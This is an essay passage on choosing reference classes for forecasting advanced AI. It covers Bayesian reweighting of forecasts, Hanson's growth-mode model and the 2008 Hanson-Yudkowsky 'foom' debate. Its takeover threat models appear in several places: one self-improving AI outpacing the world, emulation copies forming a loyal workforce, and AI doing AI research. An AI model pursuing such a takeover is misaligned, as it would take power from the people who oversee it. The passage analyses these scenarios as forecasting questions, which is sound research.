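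Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about forecasters. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, you wouldn't start preparing for aliens. Predicting elections is too unlike predicting aliens for the record to carry over. Deciding whether a forecaster's record carries over to AI requires judging how much AI resembles what the forecaster got right, and that was the original disagreement.

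In an August 2020 post, *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a LessWrong user asked how to measure similarity when you can almost always pick a class that gives the result you want. The problem had been open since Venn, and the user offered $100 to anyone who solved it before 2022.

One commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* hoped to find rational weights for the classes, but noticed that even for a share price the possible classes include every subset of companies over every stretch of time. The post's author replied that weights were better than nothing but weren't the answer. Tesla's shares stood at $1,800 at the time, but had spent 90 percent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, so their history was a poor guide. In such cases, the author derived a forecast from the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect a share to move. The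 author reported that this easily beat forecasters who built models from past prices. It worked because the author had a theory of what share prices respond to and used it to choose which numbers to look at.

### Many forecasts are easier than one

Statisticians do sometimes resolve disputes about reference classes. In court, for instance, each side can group people or goods in whatever way helps its case. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) suggests choosing between such groupings with the methods statisticians use to choose between competing models. These methods need a decent amount of data to test the models on, which the AI debate lacks.

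Roth and Tolbert show how far this can go. Suppose two computer models predict which hospital patients will need to come back, and both look accurate overall. For 1,000 of the patients, one model gives a much higher chance than the other, with average predictions of 60 percent and 30 percent. If 320 of these patients come back, the first model is badly wrong about this group, and its makers can correct it. Repeating this process can keep shrinking the disagreement, so two equally well-supported models can't go on differing greatly about a large share of patients.

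The method compares averages over groups, so it doesn't give the true chance for any one patient. Roth and Tolbert say the problem remains for a single forecast. Predicting the arrival of advanced AI requires such a forecast, and waiting for the outcome defeats the purpose of making it. But people who disagree about it could also disagree about many smaller things that will happen sooner.

### What would move the weights

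Suppose, then, that each class also comes with a prediction about some nearer event. Bayes' rule says how to change the weights once you know what happened. Multiply each weight by the probability that its class gave to what you saw, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1 again:

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + *w*₃*q*₃)

where *q*ᵢ is the probability that class *i* gave to the observed result. Classes that expected it gain weight from those that didn't.

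In the earlier example of the sceptic and the worrier, which uses invented numbers, the nearer event could be one AI company getting two years ahead of all its rivals by a set date. The chance of this is 5 percent under the class with the 1 percent estimate of catastrophe, 20 percent under the 10 percent class and 80 percent under the 60 percent class.

If the event happens, the sceptic's weights are multiplied by 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80. After rescaling, they become 0.28, 0.40 and 0.32, and her forecast of catastrophe nearly quadruples. If the event doesn't happen, the multipliers are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.20, and the worrier's weight on the alarming class falls by about half.

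| | Sceptic's forecast | Worrier's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6% | 44% |
| The company gets far ahead | 23% | 56% |
| It doesn't | 4% | 26% |
| Three such predictions fail in a row | 3% | 7% |

The last row assumes three separate events that have the same probabilities and are independent once a class is chosen. After all three, the two people nearly agree, and neither had to persuade the other that farming is or isn't like AI.

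People who cite a reference class seldom make predictions of this kind, though there are exceptions, such as a bet on when AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. Most give only a final forecast, partly because the class alone doesn't imply any other predictions. The record of farming and industry doesn't show how far ahead one software company will be in five years. To predict that, you need to explain why farming spread as it did and whether the same causes apply to software. So we can use evidence to choose between classes only after adding a theory to them, and we are then testing the theory along with the class.

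The 2026 LessWrong post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the evidence so far does little to settle the disagreement about AI risk. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the new odds between two theories are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one theory divided by its probability on the other. If both theories fit everything that has happened so far equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The post holds that this is the case with AI, because optimists and most pessimists alike expected another year without a catastrophe.

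This is right about theories that make no predictions until the end, but the post goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would make no difference. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent a year once AI reaches a certain level, and an optimist puts it at 0.1 percent. The chance of twenty years at that level without a catastrophe is then 36 percent on the pessimist's view and 98 percent on the optimist's, so twenty such years would shift the odds toward the optimist by a factor of nearly three. The pessimist can avoid this only by declining to say when the danger starts.

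The post's other argument, that the same news can push two reasonable people further apart, is harder to answer. If an AI company releases a model that finds a great many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is outrunning our ability to control it and raise her estimate of the risk. Another may think the scare will push governments to regulate in time, and lower his. Neither has misapplied Bayes' rule. The news has changed the estimate within each theory, the *p* in the earlier formula, but if it was equally likely under both theories, it doesn't change their weights. The two people can keep diverging for years while following the same events. That may help explain why few people changed their minds in a 2022 forecasting tournament on such risks, despite months of argument and money for persuading others.

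## Grouping events: growth transitions or the origin of life (2008)

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of 2008 arguing about AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) later reprinted the posts. Both men grouped advanced AI with a handful of the largest events in history. Hanson picked events after which growth became much faster, while Yudkowsky picked events after which a new kind of process began to produce complicated designs. Part of their disagreement about AI follows from this choice, though less than a reader of their posts might think.

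### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode, in Hanson's sense, is a long era in which the economy, or whatever came before it, doubled at a steady rate. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he treated his four events, from animal brains to industry, as changes to a faster mode. He had already estimated the rates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and extended the series further back with data on animal brain sizes. According to *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, the 1998 paper is still the main attempt to work out whether another growth mode might follow.

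| Era | Start | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The speed-up is the old doubling time divided by the new one. The doubling times are for the size of the largest animal brains in the first row and for the output of the human economy in the others. Hanson admitted that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

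The hunter row is also based on very little data. Our ancestors numbered perhaps 10,000 two million years ago, and there were 4 million people when farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 230,000 years if they were evenly spaced. But Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, so the even spacing is largely an assumption. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he called the data on animals, foragers and early farmers pretty poor. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had written a paper modelling the same history, thought the data so bad that fancy mathematics might add nothing to a verbal argument.

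Hanson forecast the next transition by treating it as another draw from the same distribution. If it speeds up growth as much as one of the last three did, the economy's doubling time will fall by a factor of 150, 250 or 145, from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days.

He estimated the date by counting doublings. Animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, the hunters' economy doubled about nine times, and the farmers' seven or eight. The industrial economy had already doubled about ten times by 2008. By the standard of the two earlier human eras, the next transition was overdue. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the transition will come around 2075.

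None of this identifies what would cause the transition. Hanson argued separately that the cause would have to replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no other cost is large enough. He thought the most likely candidate was brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer.

Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, forwarded an essay with this argument to a mailing list. In another essay, Hanson had concluded that the world economy absorbs even very useful technologies like the computer slowly, and that no single technology was likely to jolt it into very fast growth. Finney asked how that conclusion fit with the new forecast. The forwarded essay contains a partial answer. Ordinary machines make workers more productive, so growth still depends on how fast the population grows. If machines can do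 nearly everything people do, that limit goes away, because factories can build workers as fast as the economy needs them.

### Where "a week to a month" came from

Hanson's published numbers for 2008 are slightly inconsistent. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that earlier transitions had sped up growth 60 to 250 times and that the world economy now doubled about every 15 years. A speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months, but he put the next doubling time at a week to a month, both in the magazine and on his blog.

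The explanation is probably in the older paper, where his preferred model treats the industrial revolution as unfinished. In that model, the doubling time is slowly falling from farming's 909 years to an eventual 6.3 years, and 15 years is a point partway through. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 days and 38 days, or roughly a week to a month.

This is a slightly odd mixture, since the 60 comes from comparing farming with the 15-year figure. Using 6.3 years throughout would give a smallest speed-up of about 145. Hanson had done this in the essay Finney forwarded, where he had the economy doubling every seven to sixteen days.

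More importantly, the answer depends heavily on which curve you fit. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) announced the first version of the paper with a much wider range of doubling times, from one month to four years. One of the two models in his 2000 revision may explain why. It adds up four curves, each growing at a steady rate. Because the industrial revolution was gradual, the model needs an extra era to match it, beginning around 1730, in which output doubled every 58 years. This era splits the jump in growth rate from farming to industry into a 15-fold step and a 4-fold step. If the next transition resembles the 4-fold step, the economy will double about every four years.

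The second model lets one era blend slowly into the next, so it doesn't need the extra era, and it predicts that output will double about every one to two weeks. The average error is 1.8 percent for the first model and 1.7 percent for the second, so the historical data provide little basis for choosing between a future in which output doubles every four years and one in which it doubles every two weeks.

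Hanson preferred the second model. He also tested both by leaving out the data after 1900. The first then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the second predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The second model has also been inaccurate since then. It has the industrial mode overtaking the farming mode in 2020, when its equations imply growth of about 5.5 percent a year, but the world economy has kept growing at about 3 percent.

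Another growth transition could come, but the data don't justify a forecast as precise as a week to a month. In the abstract of the final version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

### Why first movers gained less each time

Hanson also inferred from the same events that the first movers' advantage had shrunk with each transition. This mattered more to the argument about danger than his first inference, because some people feared that an AI in somebody's basement might become powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. He gave three possible reasons for the shrinking advantage in *Outside View of Singularity*.

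The economy now doubles in fewer generations. At 25 years per generation, the hunters' economy took about 9,000 generations to double and the farmers' took 36, while the industrial economy takes less than one. If a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, the leaders now have far fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else.

Another is that people have become better at sharing information. A useful trait that passes only from parent to child can spread only if the people who have it replace everyone who lacks it. A useful idea can spread without this replacement because people can copy it from each other.

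The last is that economies have become more interdependent. Britain started the industrial revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal more relative to outsiders. As larger parts of the world come to depend on one another, it becomes harder for a small group to displace the others.

Hanson acknowledged that the first reason depends on the length of a generation, which could be very short for software. He thought the other two reflected fairly robust trends and concluded that the next transition would produce only moderate inequality.

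One commenter replied that these two trends wouldn't apply to a basement AI that didn't need to share information or depend on other thinkers. Another pointed out that rivals can easily see how a farm or a factory works, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Both objections seem reasonable, because the trends come from human groups, which lose workers to rivals, buy from suppliers and show their products to customers. The trends should carry over to AI projects to the extent that those projects do the same.

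### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In November 2008, Hanson asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to keep its best improvements to itself, use each round of better tools to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince them that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Hanson said that tools have always helped people to make better tools, but that the bursts of progress usually run out quickly, and that at most three such bursts in human history have greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

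He then offered a real example, the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. He led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood what computers were for long before almost anyone else, and he was deliberately running the kind of loop that UberTool planned. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed.

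Hanson doubted that Engelbart failed because he lacked a few more insights. He thought even a trip to the future to see modern software wouldn't have helped much, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements to be useful, and these usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If Engelbart failed for lack of these improvements, Hanson asked, why should anyone expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do better?

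Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools may have helped his team work, but they didn't change the brains that did the inventing. An AI that rewrites its own code would improve the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky said that treating the two alike was like equating a computer mouse with a bigger prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning. He titled a later post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*.

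The example is still useful because someone in 1968 could have argued fairly persuasively that Engelbart's team was about to race ahead of everyone, and would have been wrong. But it is one case, and Hanson chose it knowing how it ended. It also doesn't explain why the thousands of small improvements need a large community. An AI project would face the same obstacle if they need many users with different problems, but if they mainly need a great deal of thinking, an AI might supply it by running many copies of itself.

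### The first replicator and the first designers

Yudkowsky's post *The First World Takeover* begins with the universe before life. For billions of years stars formed and burned out, and a star that lasted unusually long did not make the next one last longer. Then a molecule or a cycle of chemicals began to copy itself.

He illustrated the effect with made-up numbers. If the chance of coming across this pattern was 1 in 10³⁰ and it then made 10 billion copies of itself, the chance rose to 1 in 10²⁰. But he thought the errors in copying mattered far more than the number of copies. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became more common, and their own copying errors produced further variations. This was the first search that could build on its earlier results.

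An observer who had watched the universe until life began would have had no trend to extrapolate towards squirrels. Yudkowsky thought you could only have foreseen them by working out how an evolutionary search would behave, and he didn't claim he would have managed it. The origin of life was also extremely local. Everything alive today descends from it, and the nearby mountains, which weighed vastly more, had no share in the outcome.

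Human design was the second break. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have seen everything in the universe except intelligence and are discussing the first humans. The Skeptic supposes that brains might produce complex designs 50 percent faster than natural selection, while the Believer thinks they might be a thousand times faster. When the Skeptic asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, the Believer can only answer that brains will think of a way.

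The joke is that the Believer is far too cautious. The boldest prediction in the dialogue is that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in a decade. Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky noted that a programmer can design something with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

The Skeptic also makes a version of Hanson's argument about first movers. The Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with these hominids, so they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas, and the two species will presumably advance together.

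A reader asked Yudkowsky how his argument differed from a surface analogy. He answered that it was one, and that the debate would have been over if it had proved anything. He wanted to stop people from rejecting a forecast merely because it sounded absurd. Another reader described the argument's limit well, saying that it makes radical change look possible without making it look probable.

Hanson accepted almost all of the history and thought it showed how much depends on whether innovations can spread. Species can't easily exchange genes, so when early humans acquired better brains, chimpanzees couldn't copy them, and the improvement could spread only as humans did. Human groups do copy one another, which limits what the first group gains. Hanson thought the key question was what would stop future innovations from spreading as they do between human groups.

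Yudkowsky replied that people can't install a better cortex. He thought AIs were unlikely to trade improvements among themselves, and that even if they did, humans couldn't use them. Hanson answered that this was the key point and that he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue it clearly. He asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach other AIs, and why a hostile AI wouldn't use its discoveries to trade instead of going to war.

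This exchange showed where the disagreement lay more clearly than the lists of events had. Farmers are the better precedent for how power would be divided among AI projects if the projects can copy each other's advances, and early humans are if they can't. But copying among AIs would protect only the other AIs. People might still be in the chimpanzees' position, though with many superior rivals instead of one.

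### Why farming was on only one list

Yudkowsky said in June 2008 that he hadn't thought of farming when considering major innovations. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he conceded that it was a watershed, but for a different reason from Hanson's. The economy may have grown a hundredfold, but he doubted that a hundred times as many people produced new ideas a hundred times as fast, especially before writing. Farming interested him because settled people trade repeatedly, which led to records of debts and then to writing.

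Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's grouping against history. If changes in the process of design matter most, he reasoned, the largest speed-ups should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record and thought that perhaps two of them matched the second group and none matched the first. The human, farming and industrial transitions also looked about equally large, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that the human one should be by far the largest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

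Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had overinterpreted him. He wanted to measure how fast good designs accumulate, and counting animals or output can give a misleading answer. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20 percent better at hunting but needs 10 percent more energy may replace the old kind. The same prey will then support fewer wolves, so the population shrinks even though the design has improved. The point is fair, but it made his own grouping harder to check against history, and he and Hanson went on to argue about what can justify a grouping at all.

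### Classes proposed by readers

Commenters on Hanson's June post suggested further classes. One of them, Tim, thought the relevant precedents were "genetic takeovers", in which a new carrier of inherited information replaces an old one. The term comes from A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed in a 1982 book that life began with minerals and that DNA later took over from them. Tim quoted others who expected machines to displace DNA in turn. He said predicting AI from farming and industry was like predicting the properties of neutron stars from those of gold and lead.

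Hanson found the class hard to understand because "genetic" was now a metaphor. He added that someone who finds cases missing should add them, not begin by declaring the other cases irrelevant. Tim replied that he had never said to throw anything out. Tim's class has an advantage over Hanson's because it directly concerns replacement, which is what people fear. But the mineral origin of life is a hypothesis, so the class has hardly any members that everyone would accept.

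A comment under *Outside View of Singularity* compared how farming, industry and AI affect workers. Farming didn't put people out of work, and the workers whom industry displaced could find other jobs, but AI might take control of most of the economy away from humans. This gives a reason to expect the class of growth transitions to be misleading about who benefits from AI, though it doesn't supply a new class.

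### How far apart were they?

In November 2008 Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They even seemed to agree that long historical trends offer some evidence about the future, but not strong evidence.

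Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single AI, programmed by hand, would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at under 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson gave a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2 that it wouldn't continue roughly as before, so he would feel only "one or two bits of surprise", the same as if a coin landed heads once or twice in a row.

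If Hanson's overall chance of a sudden takeover is under 1 percent and the series has a 1/4 chance of failing, then his chance of a takeover given that the series fails must be under 4 percent. If the series has a 1/2 chance of failing, that chance must be under 2 percent. So Hanson would have stayed confident that no single AI would suddenly take over even if he had learned that his pattern of growth modes was about to break. Most of his confidence must have come from elsewhere, and he said he relied mainly on what economists had learned about innovation and growth.

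Hanson expected life to change greatly. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In the essay that Finney forwarded, Hanson warned that wages should fall quickly as machines got cheaper, and that people who lived on wages alone could starve.

In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson described a race to build the first brain emulations, which dozens of groups would join once the cost had fallen far enough. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The winners might make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world about as much as Britain once had, but he didn't expect anyone to take over completely.

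Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, doubted that power would stay divided even in this scenario. Whoever had the first emulations could scan a few loyal experts and make millions of copies, creating a workforce with shared aims from the start. A government could do the same with soldiers and police. Hanson replied that twins fight, that ideologues split into factions, and that companies looking for profit would mostly scan people for their earning power. He admitted that one could imagine a Stalin running such a project. Shulman's objection is strong because it leads to a takeover even if Hanson is right about the technology and the fast growth. Hanson's reply depends on the copies quarrelling or the designs leaking, and his growth series doesn't show whether either would happen.

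### The return matches and the evidence by late 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

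Afterwards Hanson described how he could turn out to be wrong. There might be powerful, undiscovered insights into how to build a mind in general, and if one team built such an insight into an AI, that AI might find more of them faster than all other researchers put together. He didn't expect insights of that size. In 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he granted that machines would probably do nearly all mental tasks better than people eventually, and that growth might become much faster and uneven. He still couldn't see how one small project would out-innovate the rest of the world, and neither man had given up his main claim.

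By late 2026 several laboratories were nearly tied for the lead, which fits Hanson's view that knowledge leaks and rivals catch up. But engineers train the leading systems on large amounts of data, whereas Hanson had expected brain emulation to arrive first and Yudkowsky had imagined systems written by hand. World output isn't doubling every few months, so the growth transition Hanson forecast has yet to begin.

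On the other hand, AI now does much of the research that goes into better AI. Engelbart's team is therefore no longer the best example of a self-improving project, and part of the loop that Yudkowsky described now exists, so far in several companies at once.

A close race between AI laboratories doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he expected one project to pull ahead after AI passed some threshold in improving itself, and he didn't say it would be far ahead before then. Public models may also fail to reveal a lead that a company keeps secret. His view would gain strong support if one laboratory's lead kept widening as its AI took over more of the research. If the others kept catching up even then, Hanson's precedents of the farming and industrial transitions would look like the better guide to how power is divided.

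## Justifying the grouping: tested abstractions or causal models

Yudkowsky dismissed the comparison of AI with farming and industry as a surface analogy. Hanson objected to that label in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (19 November 2008), arguing that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on what you want to know.

### What makes something similar to a hammer

Hanson uses "abstraction" to mean a description that keeps some details of a thing and leaves out the rest. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy goes into the recoil. To work out how hard it is to carry in a tool kit, you need its volume and mass. To judge it as a wall decoration, you need its texture and colour. If a hammer and a mask match in texture and colour, that similarity is useful to a decorator but not to someone packing a tool kit.

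For Hanson, a comparison is good when the two things share the features that matter to the question. He claimed that researchers studying innovation and economic growth had already identified the features that matter for the creation of machine minds, and that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are similar in those respects. Yudkowsky preferred to describe the same history in terms of "optimization", meaning roughly how well a process searches for good designs. Hanson thought they should ask which description was more useful.

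This was a better defence than his earlier one. In 2005 he had told Yudkowsky that you can do statistical analysis on any dataset and that some models will work better than others. That doesn't tell you which model to use. By 2008 he had a reason for choosing growth economics, which was that thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out its concepts on real systems. He could also restate Yudkowsky's scenario in those terms, as a system whose ability depends mainly on its knowledge and which grows much faster once a new feedback channel opens.

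The hammer example shows that similarity depends on purpose, but people know which features of a hammer matter because they have carried a lot of tool kits. Hanson and Yudkowsky could not use experience to settle which features were relevant because nobody had seen a machine mind arrive.

### Two ways to predict the death of Socrates

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008). He said an abstraction is never neutral, because using one means lumping certain things together when you make predictions. Hanson used the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. Yudkowsky thought anyone who accepted one word for all four had very nearly accepted Hanson's conclusion.

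He then gave two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. You can note that other people who drank it died, and put Socrates in the same class. Or you can study his biochemistry and work out that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. The second prediction requires only knowing how organic molecules behave, so you could make it even if no one had drunk hemlock before.

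A causal model describes the parts of a system and how they produce an outcome. It can cover a case with no close precedent as long as the parts are familiar. In a comment on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky gave the example of the origin of life, in which the atoms behaved like all other atoms.

Readers objected that the hemlock example was loaded, since a five-year-old could make the first prediction and the second requires a college education. They also asked how much anyone knew about the underlying mechanics, and pointed out that "optimization process" is about as broad a term as "singularity". These are good objections. Chemists know a great deal about molecules, while in 2008 nobody knew much about the parts of a self-improving AI. Applying one label to natural selection, human engineers and future machines also lumps them together.

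Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about the hammer. Volume and mass are not quite the right features for predicting how hard something is to carry, because a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but is a nuisance to pack. When someone mentions the pin, you immediately add shape to the list, because you can imagine trying to get it into the box. You were already using a causal model to decide which features mattered. Yudkowsky thought that any grouping of AI with farming must rest on a similar model of why the two are alike, and he wanted Hanson to describe it.

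He seems to be right, and Hanson's answer gives him some support. When asked whether his category was simply "things that do sudden growth speedups", Hanson said the list of events was not arbitrary and appealed to theories of how growth works. So Hanson needed an inside view to choose his cases, as the chemical company did with its olefin plant. He could accept this and still say his inside view was the better tested of the two.

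### The weak inside view

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky explains when he would trust the inside view and when he would trust the outside view. If you can predict every part of a system precisely, you can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen, such as the path of the first moon rocket. If the case is causally similar to past ones, he thinks the outside view works better. But if the case is new and the forces behind it have changed, you can't calculate the outcome, and appealing to similar cases leads to an argument about which cases are similar.

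For new things he recommended a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the reasons strongly favor one side. For example, one could say that things should speed up, but a forecast that the doubling time will halve would be too precise.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had partly come up with this scheme after reaching his conclusion. When the two met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking whether the theory's predictions fit past growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, because it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. Hanson's suggestion was reasonable, because a theory that predicts only a direction is hard to prove wrong, particularly if it gives no date.

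It is also hard to say when a case is new enough to need the weak inside view. Yudkowsky tried to address this in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue from June 2008. In its example, if you have seen many people sleep for eight hours, you can expect the same of the next person, but you should be less confident about a cat. The character Plato asks whether software managers will then claim that their project differs from all others as a cat differs from a human. The other speaker answers that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. That may be so, but it doesn't help you tell a foolish manager from one whose project really is new.

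### Moore's law after the engineers change

Yudkowsky's main example of a bad extrapolation was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every 18 months. He objected to extending the trend past the arrival of machines that could do the chip engineers' work, because the engineers' thinking was a large part of what produced it. He did not object to extending it from 2008 to 2015, though he noted that a trend can break without any great change in its causes, as had just happened with house prices.

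Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls putting this to Kurzweil in about 2001. Kurzweil had a graph that extended Moore's law smoothly to the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. He answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, though he allows that Kurzweil was answering on the spot.

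His own rough calculation goes the other way. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers in 18 months. If the researchers themselves run on computers, they then think twice as fast and need only 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

at which point speed becomes infinite. The same idea can be written as an equation. Let *x* be the amount of thinking time that the researchers have had, and suppose that computer speed is *e*ˣ. For human researchers, *x* grows steadily with the calendar, so speed grows exponentially. Researchers who run on their own chips accumulate thinking time at the speed of those chips:

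d*x*/d*t* = *e*ˣ, so *x* = −ln(*C* − *t*) and speed = 1/(*C* − *t*)

Here *C* is a constant, and speed goes to infinity when *t* reaches it.

Yudkowsky didn't believe the 36-month figure, and he expected physical limits to stop the process. The figure isn't stable even under his own assumptions, because it falls to about 26 months if the researchers can use each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling. He wanted to keep only the conclusion that faster researchers would make faster progress.

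This conclusion is hard to deny, but it is much weaker than an explosion. Chip makers also have to build factories and run experiments, and Yudkowsky notes that fast researchers would need fast tools as well. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 18 months go to thinking and 6 to building and testing. Even infinitely fast thought would only cut the doubling time to 6 months. Progress would be three times as fast, a big change, but not enough for one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a week. To predict an explosion, you need to know how much of the work is thinking and how quickly the rest can speed up.

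### The Lucas critique

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares this problem to one in economics. The Phillips curve describes how inflation tends to be low when unemployment is high, and vice versa. Economists had observed this pattern while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. A government might conclude from the curve that it could raise employment by accepting more inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped moderating inflation in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and acted accordingly. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

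In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew a general lesson from this, now called the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data may hold only because people behaved in a certain way, and a new policy can change how they behave. Lucas argued that economists should therefore predict a policy's effects by modeling things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists say that such a model has microfoundations.

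Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to chips. Moore's law is a pattern in past data that human engineers helped produce, and AI that does their work would change what produces it. He contrasts this lesson with that of the outside view, which is to prefer quantities you can measure and beware of inventing ones you can't. Transistors are easy to count, but nobody has measured how difficult the next improvement is or how much knowledge it takes.

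The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust an old curve, but it doesn't supply a new one. Economists who took Lucas's advice could at least study how workers and firms behave, but Yudkowsky needed to know how much harder it gets to improve a mind as the mind gets better, and there was no data on that.

The critique also seems to weaken Kurzweil's argument more than Hanson's. Kurzweil assumed a single trend would continue even after its causes changed. Hanson's cases were themselves changes in what drove growth, and he asked how large such changes usually are. Yudkowsky could still answer, as he had about Engelbart's mouse, that farming and industry barely changed the human brain, so they can't show what happens when the brain improves too.

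The paper also suggests using history to test theories, rather than arguing over which past growth curve AI will follow, as people in the debate had done. The past curves are all real, so a good theory should fit every one of them. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power, so a theory that explains progress by hardware alone is wrong. And if every gain in intelligence were vastly harder to achieve than the one before, you would have to explain why evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

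This is probably the most useful proposal in the exchange, because a case that the theory's proponent didn't choose can prove such a theory wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for mistakes.

### Test near, apply far

Hanson thought that this difficulty should worry Yudkowsky more than it did. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, posted on 3 December 2008, he wrote that new theories and concepts are far too easy to generate, and that people find the good ones by testing them on subjects they know a lot about. Companies used to ask him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to test any doubts on subjects where many similar forecasts can be checked within a short time. Similarly, he thought that someone who invents a new kind of matter to explain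 the huge voids in the distant universe should ask where to find or make some nearby.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that could have been tested before it. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence an observer would have had, and that some may well not have had enough to do a decent job. This is a real concession, because his rule could fail on the kind of event they were arguing about. But that doesn't mean the observer should have trusted an untested theory. Someone free to invent theories about the first humans could have invented hundreds, with no way to tell which was right.

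Hanson's demand also showed that Yudkowsky had little evidence for a claim so important to his forecast. Yudkowsky had argued that natural selection met no diminishing returns as it improved brains, at least up to the human level. Part of his evidence was that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Hanson asked whether any existing research had found this lack of diminishing returns, said that the finding would be quite publishable with more analysis, and added that a factor of four was far from enough to show it. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether anyone had looked into the question, but thought his evidence was good enough for his purpose.

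### One record, several explanations

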